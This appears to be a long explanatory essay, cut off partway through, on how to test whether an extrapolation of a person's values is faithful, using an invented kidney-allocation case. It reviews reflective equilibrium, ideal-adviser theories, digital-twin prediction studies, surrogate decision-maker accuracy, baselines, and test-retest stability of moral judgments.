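# Testing whether an extrapolation of someone's values is faithful

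## What it is to extrapolate a person's values, and what "faithful" could mean

To extrapolate a person's values is to work out what those values imply for a case the person has not considered, or what the person would think after further reflection. People often do this for one another, as when a daughter chooses a treatment for her unconscious father, or an executor applies a vague will to a house that the dead woman bought after writing it. Moral philosophers have built theories on this kind of extrapolation, and anyone can now ask a language model to attempt it from a page or two of someone's writing. An extrapolation is faithful if it follows from the person's own values, and not from the views of whoever worked it out, a stereotype, or how the question was asked.

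Mara, an invented person, has views on how a hospital should allocate donor kidneys. In a short statement, she wrote that need comes first and that nobody should lose a place because of how they have lived. She also judged a series of paired cases, each with two patients and one kidney, and regularly passed over patients who had committed violent crimes. Someone wants to know what her values imply about criminal records, which her statement never mentions. Extrapolation A is that a record should not count, and extrapolation B is that it should count somewhat. Her statement supports A and her choices support B, but the two extrapolations contradict each other.

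### Source, procedure, result

Extrapolating a person's values involves a source, a procedure and a result. The source is what the extrapolator (a person, a fixed method or an AI model) starts from, such as Mara's statement, an interview with her or her recorded judgments. The procedure is what the extrapolator does with the source. The result is a claim about what her values imply beyond the source, and "extrapolation" below means this claim.

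The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early description of the procedure in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He called it a "dynamic" that uses knowledge about a person and the world to produce an interpretation of what the person wants, in a deeper sense than what they happen to ask for. He warned, jokingly, that the same name could be given to a process that imagines the person replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. This matters in practice because a sentence that begins "Mara would say" looks the same whether or not it draws on anything about Mara. An extrapolation can also go wrong because the information it starts from is incomplete. An extrapolator who has only Mara's statement won't learn that her choices conflict with it.

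Extrapolating is also different from imitating. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A perfect imitator of Fred would ask for box A, while someone extrapolating from what Fred wants would give him box B. Yudkowsky describes in several ways what would be wrong with giving Fred box A: Fred would be disappointed, he would look back and wish he had chosen otherwise, he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and he would have picked B had he known. These are all true in Fred's case, but in Mara's some may be true without the others, since she may feel no regret about a choice that conflicts with what she wrote.

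Unlike an imitator, which copies a person's mistakes along with everything else, an extrapolator has to decide what counts as a mistake. That is easy in Fred's case, because a fact about a box settles it, but it is most of the problem in Mara's. Either her treatment of patients with violent pasts is a lapse from her principle, or the principle is a careless summary of what she cares about, and no fact about kidneys can settle which.

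### Where the idea comes from

The philosophical method closest to this is reflective equilibrium, which Nelson Goodman described for rules of inference and John Rawls brought into moral philosophy. A person starts from her moral judgments, looks for principles that fit and explain them, and where the two clash revises one or the other until they agree. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, gives the reason for starting from judgments at all: nobody can convincingly derive moral principles from morally neutral facts. Rawls wanted only considered judgments, those a person makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose by the answer. (The term has a slightly more practical sense below: a judgment that someone makes with time, relevant information and a chance to revise.)

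The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* contrasts two versions of reflective equilibrium, which differ in how much a person's judgments may change. In the narrow version, she smooths out irregularities and otherwise keeps her initial judgments. In the wide version, which Rawls endorsed, she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about people and society. She may then give up any of her initial judgments, and Rawls accepted that her sense of justice might change radically.

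Rawls held that people have considered judgments at every level of generality. So Mara's maxim about how people have lived is as much a judgment as her choice between two patients, and neither takes priority just because it is more general or more specific. Mara must also do the adjusting herself. Even an elegant principle changes the equilibrium only if she comes to accept it, and an extrapolator can only forecast where she would end up.

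Rawls and Joseph Raz disagree about which judgments may go into the source. Rawls proposed discarding judgments that a person makes with hesitation. Raz objected that low confidence makes a judgment likely to be given up during reflection but is no reason to exclude it from the start. Suppose Mara hesitated over the paired cases but wrote her statement confidently. An extrapolator who follows Rawls discards the hesitant choices, and so has largely settled on A before extrapolating. Raz's position seems safer for finding out what Mara thinks.

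Ideal-adviser theories use an imagined person where reflective equilibrium uses a process. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) takes an individual A and imagines A+, who is A with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no defect in his reasoning about means and ends. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want if he were in A's circumstances. Asking A+ what he wants for himself would give the wrong answer, because A may badly need information that A+ already has. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but cannot tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

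Railton holds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus wishes for them. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would have the wish. If the same holds for Mara, then A or B is correct because of something about her as she is now, and the imagined better-informed Mara is only a way of identifying it. But Railton was analysing what is good *for* a person, and Mara's question is what she thinks hospitals owe to strangers, so his argument for this structure may not carry over, even though the structure does.

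Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons. *Swimming Upstream* summarises it as the view that to say someone has a reason to act is to say that their ideally rational self would want them to. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* counts views that appeal to what we would want under idealised conditions as the most influential subjective accounts of well-being. But others, including Zhuang in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, reject Railton's version, and Smith now thinks his own earlier account of how we can criticise basic desires was wrong (*Rethinking The Moral Problem*, 2024).

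Yudkowsky's proposal is similar but has more parts. He was writing about what an extremely powerful AI should do for humanity as a whole, and "coherent" in his title refers to agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes. Without that requirement, the proposal for one person is to find what they would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown further in company with others. He also introduced "distance" as a rough measure of how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. They would readily agree to a short-distance extrapolation once it was explained. At medium distance they would agree only after long education and argument, and at long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

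One of his cases is close to Mara's. Fred hates Steve and decides to kill him, giving the made-up reason that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who does not hate. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred does not want the killing in the deeper sense, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. He classes this as a medium-distance extrapolation. The reasoning depends on the stipulation that we can look inside Fred's mind and see both the hatred and the wish to be rid of it. Nobody can look inside Mara's mind that way. Her choices may come from a dislike she would disown, or from a conviction about violence that she has never written down.

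### Three things to be faithful to

Calling an extrapolation faithful to Mara could mean that it matches the judgments she would give now, those she would give after reflection, or what her text implies.

If the target is her present judgments, B does better. Her past paired choices are the best evidence of what she would choose in the next pair, and in them violent crime counts against a patient. This is also the only target for which imitation would be enough, because a perfect imitator would give Mara's answers, including her lapses. But her answers may depend on how she is asked. If she is asked in general terms whether a criminal record should count, she may well say no, in line with her statement, yet when shown two patients she may choose as before. Railton observed that the instruments we use to sample preferences, and even just reflecting on them, tend to change the preferences people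 express. So we need to specify the form of the question when we ask what she would say now.

Suppose Mara compares her choices with her statement and thinks about the conflict for a week. She might decide, like the imagined calmer Fred, that she had been punishing people and doesn't want to, which leads to A. She might decide instead that when she wrote "how they have lived" she was thinking of drinkers and smokers and never meant to cover assault, which leads to B. Or she might reach a third answer, for instance that a past crime doesn't matter in itself but a patient's present danger to other people does. The source does not determine which answer she would reach, so an extrapolator who reports one of them as Mara's reflective view is making a forecast. Yudkowsky advised people dealing with a friend not to extrapolate beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because our guesses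 are too unreliable and our urge to run other people's lives is too strong.

If the test is what her statement implies, A does better. A violent crime is part of how someone has lived, and Mara's clause about how people have lived rules it out as a reason for a patient to lose a place. Her clause about need would not be enough on its own, since "first" does not mean "only" and a criminal record could still come second. A reader can work this out without knowing anything else about Mara, much as a court can interpret a contract, and the result might dismay her. If the source also includes the paired choices, the implication is less clear, because the source then contains the conflict.

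Two people may therefore agree about Mara but disagree about whether A is faithful. Which target matters depends on how the extrapolation will be used. A hospital that wants to know how she would vote at next week's meeting needs her present judgments. If she has asked someone to draft a policy on her behalf, her reflective judgments are probably the better guide. If the hospital has adopted her statement as its rule, the text of the statement is the better guide.

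### Faithful, plausible, right

Researchers who study explanations of AI models have faced a similar confusion, and their terms are useful here. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can be very plausible and not at all faithful. For example, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will learn to produce explanations that people find natural. If developers then use it to explain another model's decisions after the fact, nothing ties its explanations to how that model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and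 mistakes a persuasive explanation for the real basis of the prediction.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, catch more of the model's errors and do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness to the reader as separate qualities that need separate evaluation.

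For Mara, plausibility is how convincing an extrapolation sounds as something she would think. A reader who has seen only her statement will find A convincing and B jarring. A reader who assumes that most people hold a patient's violence against them may find B more natural, but that is a guess about people in general rather than about Mara. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who cannot see inside a model can only report what convinces them. That rule is too strict to apply fully to Mara, because she knows her own values better than a user knows the inside of a neural network. But her view of them is imperfect too, as Fred's invented reason for killing Steve shows, so her "yes, that's me" may reflect her values or only how well the extrapolation reads.

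Whether an extrapolation is faithful is also separate from whether the values it returns are right. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu, who defines a faithful explanation as one that describes how the model decided, whether or not that is a correct argument for the answer. The same distinction applies to people. Railton granted that, on his account, people might have objective interests in things the rest of us find wrong or repulsive, and he preferred to call such things morally bad rather than change the account. If it is unjust to consider criminal records when allocating kidneys, then B is mistaken, but it may still be Mara's view. An extrapolator that returns A because A is just has attributed its own ethics to her, even if she happens to agree. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to score extrapolations of Mara's values against an ethics committee's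 verdicts, since the score would measure agreement with the committee rather than faithfulness to Mara.

The borrowed distinction fits imperfectly, because an explanation of a model concerns a decision the model has already made, so there was some process for it to describe. An extrapolation often concerns a judgment Mara has not made, and it is less clear what it has to match. Jacovi and Goldberg's other main proposal is to replace the verdict "faithful or not" with degrees, and to let a method be faithful enough for some kinds of input and not for others. This may be easier to transfer. An extrapolator might be reliable about how Mara weighs medical need but unreliable about crime.

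### Four tests

Some philosophers doubt that there is always a single answer for an extrapolation to be faithful to. Those who think there is one can look for four kinds of evidence.

- **Prediction:** the investigator keeps some of Mara's judgments from the extrapolator (held-out judgments) and checks how many of them it gets right.
- **Stability:** the investigator asks the same question again later, or in other words, and checks whether the answer stays the same.
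- **Endorsement:** Mara reads the extrapolation and the reasons for it, and says whether she accepts it.
- **Fidelity to the source:** independent readers go through what Mara wrote and judge whether the extrapolation follows from it.

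## The view that a faithful extrapolation predicts judgments it has not seen

Mara has judged a series of paired cases, so an investigator can test an extrapolation of her values by hiding some of those judgments and counting how many it predicts. On the predictive view, an extrapolation is faithful to Mara to the extent that it predicts the hidden judgments.

This test is appealing largely because the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the extrapolation. If readers decide how well it fits Mara, a well-written extrapolation has an advantage over a clumsy one, and if Mara decides, she may prefer whichever makes her look fair. But she made the hidden choices before anyone wrote the extrapolation, so good prose can't change them, and an extrapolation that everybody admired can still fail. Anyone who has the record can repeat the count, including someone who dislikes her views.

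Predictive success is also some evidence that an extrapolator has captured Mara's values. An extrapolator that attributes its own ethics to her will be right where they agree and make most of its errors where they differ. One that relies on a stereotype will fail where she departs from it. So an extrapolator that keeps predicting her correctly across many such cases has probably learned something about what drives her choices, although it could also predict well for the wrong reason.

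A prediction also has to be definite. Extrapolation B, that a criminal record should count somewhat, predicts nothing until someone says how large a difference in medical need would outweigh a record. Suppose the extrapolator settles on a figure, and the investigator hides 20 of Mara's pairs. In 12 of them neither patient has a record, so A and B make the same predictions, and both get 10 right. In the other 8, the patient with a violent conviction is slightly sicker. A predicts that Mara will choose that patient, and B predicts that she will choose the other one. She chooses the other one in 6 of the 8, so B gets 16 of the 20 right and A gets 12.

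So B predicts better, but the difference comes entirely from eight pairs, and someone tossing a coin would get at least six of eight right about one time in seven. The chance of getting at least 24 of 32 right, the same success rate, is below 1%. Published studies pool answers from hundreds or thousands of people, which makes their averages precise. An investigator who cares only about Mara needs many judgments from her, especially ones on which the rival extrapolations disagree.

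### Which judgments to hide

The simplest method is to hide judgments at random. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) splits each person's ratings this way, with at least two visible and two hidden. This test is fairly easy because the hidden judgments resemble the visible ones. If half of Mara's pairs about violent crime stay visible, the extrapolator can infer B directly from them.

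Hiding pairs by topic is a harder test, and closer to what people want extrapolation for. The investigator withholds every pair that involves a criminal record and leaves Mara's statement and her other choices. An extrapolator would then most likely arrive at A, because the statement suggests it, and would get most of the hidden pairs wrong. So the choice of what to hide can affect both the extrapolation and its score. Only the topic split tests whether an extrapolator can predict Mara's judgments about a kind of case it has never seen her consider.

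In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had language models predict people's survey answers from those they had given before 2023. The data came from a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly. In one of the two tasks, the earlier answers came from one-off surveys and the later ones from the panel's standing questionnaires on subjects such as health, religion and politics, so the type of question changed too. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers with no information about the person, 50.7% with their background details, and about 53% when it was also given a summary of their earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers.

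A date split mimics the position of someone who has an old record of a person's views and must say what that person thinks now. Its drawback is that people change their minds. If Mara's views have softened since the cutoff, the investigator will mark an extrapolator wrong for being faithful to her earlier views.

With any method, some hidden answers may leak into the source. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) took unusual care to prevent this in the November 2026 version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, then gave the same people questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They used other researchers' interview script so that they could not tailor it to the survey. They then checked all 54,694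 pairings of an interview question with a survey question, first with a language model and then by eye, and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, leaving 150.

The interviews still contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Looking up an answer that someone gave in passing is hardly extrapolation, though inferring one may be. In Park and colleagues' example, a participant mentions being enrolled in school, and the model infers that a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. The inference is sound, but it concerns the participant's circumstances and doesn't require understanding their values. Inferences like this may account for much of a high score on a general survey.

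Answers can also leak through a model's training data. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins, which are language models supplied with one person's data and asked to answer as that person. In a classic experiment that was probably in the models' training data, the twins showed a strong default effect, which is the tendency to stick with a preselected option. They showed no default effect in a new version of the experiment. A textbook dilemma about transplants would therefore be a poor test of an extrapolation of Mara, because the model's training data may already include how most people answer it.

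### What to compare the score with

Medical researchers ran prediction tests on people well before anyone ran them on language models. When a patient cannot communicate, clinicians ask a surrogate, usually a relative, to choose what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) reviewed how well surrogates do this, covering 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes the method, in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios and each surrogate separately predicted the patient's answers.

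*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* summarizes a review in which surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law, and earlier conversations about treatment made no significant difference. A later review of dementia care, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a similar median of 71%. Its evidence on conversation is more mixed, since one 1994 study linked prior discussion to a 29% increase in accuracy. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, describes surrogates' accuracy as hard to improve by planning or talking.

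These percentages mean little until we know how hard the questions were. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 surrogates predicted whether a patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment after a stroke. They were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always predicted the drug would have been right 97.5% of the time.

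One correction for this is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often patients and surrogates would agree if each group said "yes" as often as it did, but independently of the other. In the stroke case that is about 95.1%, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. Across the study's four scenarios, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time, while kappa ranged from −0.02, which is no better than chance, to 0.18.

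The more general remedy is a baseline, the score of a predictor that lacks the information whose value we want to measure. The stranger who always says "yes" is one baseline. Stricter ones are a model given only someone's age, sex and politics, and the same model given no personal data, which shows how well it predicts from general knowledge alone. The person-specific gain is how much better an extrapolation predicts its own subject than such a baseline does. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, used two baselines when they had several older models fill in a personality questionnaire from people's social-media posts. One was the model's answers without any posts, and the other was based on how people in general score. Giving the models a user's posts did not consistently improve their predictions, which would not have been clear from the error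 rate alone.

Suppose most people who judged Mara's 20 pairs also passed over the violent patients, and that always predicting the most common choice gets 16 right. B then has no person-specific gain. B may still be true of Mara, since a person can sincerely hold ordinary views, but the test no longer gives evidence that the extrapolator learned B from her.

Generic prediction can be surprisingly accurate. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), people read pairs of short life stories and said which life they would prefer for themselves. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4's choices correlated 0.33 with people's choices when it answered at once and 0.36 when it reasoned first, or agreement about two-thirds of the time. So the model's choice predicts a randomly chosen person's answer better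 than another person's choice does.

Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model identifies the life most people prefer in 86% to 92% of pairs, and it answers more consistently than people do. Its performance hardly improved when they gave it each person's demographics and answers to eight questions about attitudes. They do not conclude that the model captures individual preferences, which they describe as beyond what their evidence can establish. If Mara had taken part, the model could have predicted her choices quite well without any information about her.

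### What digital twins predict

Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to build several simulations of each participant, then compared the simulations' answers to the 150 survey questions with the participant's own. Always choosing the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. A simulation given only the person's demographic details was right only 60.4% of the time. One given the interview transcript scored 69.4%, and one given the transcript and the person's other survey answers scored 72.8%. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

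The richest simulations were therefore 13.5 points more accurate than predicting the most common answer and 12.4 points more accurate than simulations based on demographics. This gain seems to come from information about the individual. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues also ran a generic simulation with no personal information. The demographic simulation agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time, so it was mostly giving the model's standard answers. The simulation with interview and surveys agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. Much of the gain required surprisingly little interview material. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy with the interview alone fell only to 67.1%.

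Three of the authors have since founded a company that develops such simulations, though the study's design and data collection came first. They also report a clear failure in predicting how participants played economic games for real money, which involved sharing, trusting and cooperating. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for the demographic simulation, 0.29 for the simulation with interview and surveys, and 0.28 for guessing the average choice for everyone. The two-hour interview about a participant's life did not help to predict their choices in these games. Mara's values concern how to divide something scarce between other people, so this result may be more relevant to her than the survey questions are.

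Peng and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about twins. They had each person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other matters. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people, covering 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation, and compared the people's answers with their twins'. They measured accuracy by how close the answers were, so a twin that answers 6 on a 7-point scale when the person answered 5 is off by one-sixth of the range and scores 0.833. The full twins averaged 0.748. Twins with only demographic details scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance, and the model with no personal data scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629, because even a random answer is often close to the right one on this kind of scale.

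The two groups differ partly in what they asked. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion, family and work, which people also talk about in a two-hour interview about their lives. Many of the new studies were far from anything in the twins' data, and Park and colleagues' predictions also failed on the games, which were similarly remote from the interviews. The model may explain some of the difference, since Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, but the newer models they tried did no better. Distance from the source may not explain the whole difference, but it fits both sets of results. This is discouraging for extrapolation, which people mostly want for cases that the source does not cover.

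### Correlation across people and across questions

Peng and colleagues also report an average correlation of 0.20 between twins' and people's answers, which is weak by most standards. They point out that Park and colleagues had reported a much higher correlation for their twins, but had calculated it differently. Park and colleagues correlated each person's answers with their twin's across all the questions, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation for each question across all participants.

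A small example shows how much the two can differ. Mara rates three patients' claims to a kidney 7, 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. The average ratings in a large group are 6, 2 and 4. Someone who knows only these averages predicts 6, 2 and 4 for everybody. Across the three questions, this prediction correlates 0.99 with Mara's ratings, even though it uses no information about her, because nearly everyone agrees about which patient is most urgent. Across people, it has no correlation with anything, because it is the same for each of them.

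The correlation across people is usually more informative for testing faithfulness, since it rises only if the predictions reflect how one person differs from another. It can't be calculated from Mara's answers alone, so an investigator has to put the same cases to other people and have the extrapolator predict their answers too.

Correlation can also improve while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Demographic twins answer 3 for both, so each is off by one point. Full twins answer 3 and 5, so each is still off by one point, but they put the two people in the right order. Something similar happened across the 164 outcomes, where full twins were no more accurate than demographic twins but correlated better with people's answers (0.197 versus 0.145).

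Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found that such predictions can match a person's profile more closely than the person's own answers. They built synthetic versions of 14,000 respondents to a European survey, using each person's background and personal values, and had two models answer 15 questions about attitudes. The models' answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the answer expected from someone with that profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers. People's own answers correlated 0.44 with the expected answer for their profile, so they differed from it more than the models' answers did.

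Group averages will not reveal this. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) observe that randomly shuffling predictions among the people they describe would leave the overall distribution unchanged. The same shuffle is a useful check on an extrapolation. If Mara's extrapolation predicts her colleagues' choices as well as it predicts her own, there is little reason to call it an extrapolation of her values in particular.

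### Dividing by test-retest agreement

People do not always repeat their own answers, so researchers often report normalised accuracy, which is a model's accuracy divided by test-retest agreement (how often people give the same answer when asked again). Wang and colleagues cite an example from another set of twins, whose 71.7% accuracy became 87.7% of the human benchmark. The division raises the score of every predictor, including those that know nothing about Mara, though it seems unfair to expect a model to predict her better than she predicts herself. The table shows this calculation for Park and colleagues' results.

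| Predictor | Accuracy | Divided by 79.5% | Points above the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% | −24.3 |
| Sample's commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 1.1 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 10.1 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 13.5 |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 20.2 |

A twin that reaches 92% of human consistency can seem to have captured more about the person than it has, because giving everybody the most common answer already reaches 75%. It is fairer to measure from that baseline. The richest simulations cover 13.5 of the 20.2 points between the baseline and people's own consistency, or about two-thirds, which is still a substantial achievement.

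There is a further problem, which is that test-retest agreement is not really a ceiling. Suppose Mara faces a choice between two options and gives her usual answer 90% of the time, whatever causes the exceptions. If her two answers are independent, they agree when both are usual or both are unusual:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

Her test-retest agreement is therefore 82%. But a model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 90/82, or about 110%. Her second answer predicts her first less accurately than the model does because both of her answers vary, while the model's prediction does not.

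The same holds with more than two options. If she picks the options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, her two answers agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + …, which is never more than the largest of those probabilities, and that largest probability is the perfect model's score. The two are equal only if she always gives the same answer or picks equally often among the options she uses.

The gap can be large in practice. In Abdel Haq and colleagues' study, people who saw the same pair of life stories again after four weeks made the same choice 74% of the time. The researchers model this by assuming that people choose at random about 30% of the time and otherwise follow a settled preference. A random choice between two stories picks the preferred one half the time, so on these assumptions people choose the life they prefer in about 85% of cases. A model that correctly predicted everyone's settled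 preferences would therefore match about 85% of their choices, eleven points above the supposed ceiling of 74%.

Test-retest agreement can also be misleadingly high, because people who remember what they said two weeks ago may repeat it to be consistent. This doesn't make them any easier to predict. It seems best to report the raw accuracy, the baselines and the test-retest figure side by side, so readers can see how much the extrapolation could have improved on the baselines.

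### Predicting from a written account of someone's values

A digital twin with a long transcript may predict someone well without producing a statement of what that person values. Sorensen and colleagues tried basing predictions on such a statement. One language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile, a short plain-language description of the values that might explain them. A second model is given the profile but not the ratings, and predicts the ratings that the researchers withheld. This is close to extrapolating Mara's values, because the profile is a claim about the person that others can read and dispute.

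They measured how much each kind of information helped by how far it lowered the second model's surprise. If a model gives Mara's actual answer a probability of 50%, its surprise is −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit. If reading her profile raises that probability to 80%, the surprise falls to about 0.32 bits, so the profile reduced surprise on that question by 0.68 bits. Averaged over many hidden ratings, this measure rewards a model for confidence when it is right and penalises it heavily for confidence when it is wrong.

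The researchers used six collections of ratings, including political opinions, moral judgments and decisions about whether a comment was toxic. On the four large ones, the best profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings the first model had used to write them. Demographic details added little except on the political questions, where party affiliation is a strong clue. So a page of prose about someone's values can preserve most of the useful information in a sample of their judgments, at least for judgments of the same kind.

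It is less clear how individual these profiles are. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into eight groups and gave everyone in a group the same profile, they predicted political opinions and toxicity ratings about as well as with a separate profile for each person. Group profiles worked less well for moral judgments and hate-speech ratings. An extrapolation can therefore predict well beyond what demographics allow and still describe a type of person rather than an individual, though a more precise type than one defined by age and sex.

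They also warn that several sets of values may fit the same ratings, so the first model may just pick one. For example, one profile of Mara might say that she holds past violence against people, and another that she worries about whom a patient might hurt in future. Both predict that she will pass over a patient with a recent conviction for assault. To tell them apart, the investigator needs a hidden pair for which their predictions differ, such as one that includes a frail man of eighty who committed his only assault at twenty.

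### Quick judgments and slow ones

A prediction test can only use judgments that someone has made, and most judgments researchers collect are quick. The first round of surveys in Park and colleagues' study contained more than 200 questions, and participants typically finished it in under an hour. Quick judgments may be good enough for forecasting Mara's vote next week, but an investigator testing a claim about her reflective view has to hide considered judgments.

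Slow judgments are expensive to collect. Owain Evans and colleagues tried to avoid that cost in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). They collected quick and slow judgments from the same people, on whether political statements were true and on rough numerical estimates, and tested whether algorithms could predict the slow ones with help from the more plentiful quick ones. They concluded that their data had serious limitations and presented the work mainly as a guide for later attempts. Even a success would have been hard to apply to Mara, because their questions had correct answers that people could move towards by thinking longer, and it isn't obvious that questions about kidneys and criminal records have such answers.

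Testers cannot obtain some of the judgments they need. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* points out that the best test of a surrogate would compare the surrogate's prediction with what the patient wants while incapacitated, but nobody can find that out, so researchers use what people say about hypothetical scenarios instead. Yudkowsky's medium-distance extrapolations raise the same difficulty, because they predict judgments that Mara would make only after years of study, and nobody can collect those judgments now to check the predictions.

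A week is more manageable. The investigator could give Mara her statement and a fresh set of pairs, let her take as long as she likes over each, and score A and B against her answers. B predicted her quick choices better, but A may do better on the slow ones.

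## The view that a faithful extrapolation survives asking again

Scoring A and B against Mara's slow judgments makes sense only if she would give much the same judgments on another day. Suppose she passes over a patient with a criminal record on Monday and chooses him on Thursday, having learned nothing in between. Then her Monday answer depended on something about that day, perhaps her mood or the pair she had just seen, and an extrapolation built on that answer would depend on it too. On the stability view, an extrapolation is faithful only if asking again gives the same answer when nothing relevant has changed.

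In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) imagine a doctor who says one day that a district should spread its medical resources equally across hospitals, and the next day that it should put them where they will treat the most patients. We wouldn't know which policy the doctor prefers, or whether the doctor prefers either. Even if the doctor has a settled preference, a survey that gets a different answer each day is not a reliable way to find it.

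An investigator can test whether Mara's answers are stable by asking her the same questions again. The investigator can also test the extrapolation procedure by repeating it on the same answers with reworded instructions, the steps in a different order, or a different model. Even a perfect extrapolator has no stable starting point if Mara's own answers vary. If her answers are stable but the extrapolations vary, the problem is in the procedure, and asking her more questions won't fix it.

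### Asking the person again

Boerstler and colleagues had people choose between two kidney patients, with 60 pairs per session and up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients left and right and shuffled the order of their details to make the pairs harder to recognise. They ran two studies and analysed only people who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 in one study and 52 in the other.

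On pairs where nearly everyone agreed about who should get the kidney, people gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, they gave a different answer about 10–18% of the time, according to the abstract, though the figures for the individual controversial pairs range from 10% to 14%. In the larger study, only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all the repeated pairs.

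Slips of the mouse don't explain this. In the larger study, each choice had a confirmation window, and people went back to change their choice less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either, because people took longer over answers that differed from their usual one (about 14 seconds against 9 on one pair). The researchers inferred from each person's choices how much weight they gave to each detail, then used those weights to score the patients. A small gap between the two patients' scores was the best predictor of wavering.

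On one controversial pair, patient A received 52.9% of all choices, but people stuck to their usual answer 86.4% of the time on average. So most of them had a view rather than guessing, and their views differed.

Boerstler and colleagues point out that wavering can even be consistent. Someone who is indifferent between two patients may choose one today and the other tomorrow without changing how they decide. A faithful extrapolation would say that the person has no preference between them, and an extrapolator that confidently names either patient is wrong. Unfortunately, close pairs are also the most informative about where a person draws the line. A and B make different predictions about Mara only when greater need and a clean record favour different patients, and those may well be the pairs on which she wavers.

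### Response stability and model stability

Several of the same researchers then ran a larger study. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, report on 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, usually about two days apart, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Eight details described each patient, including the number of past violent crimes. Six pairs came back twice in each session. In one of these, given in the paper's extended version (2025), one patient is obese and has no children, no drinking habit and no convictions. The other has a normal weight and three children, but had one drink a day and has two convictions for violent crime. They are otherwise identical.

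The researchers measured how steady someone was on a repeated pair like this:

response stability = times the person gave their more common answer / times they saw the pair

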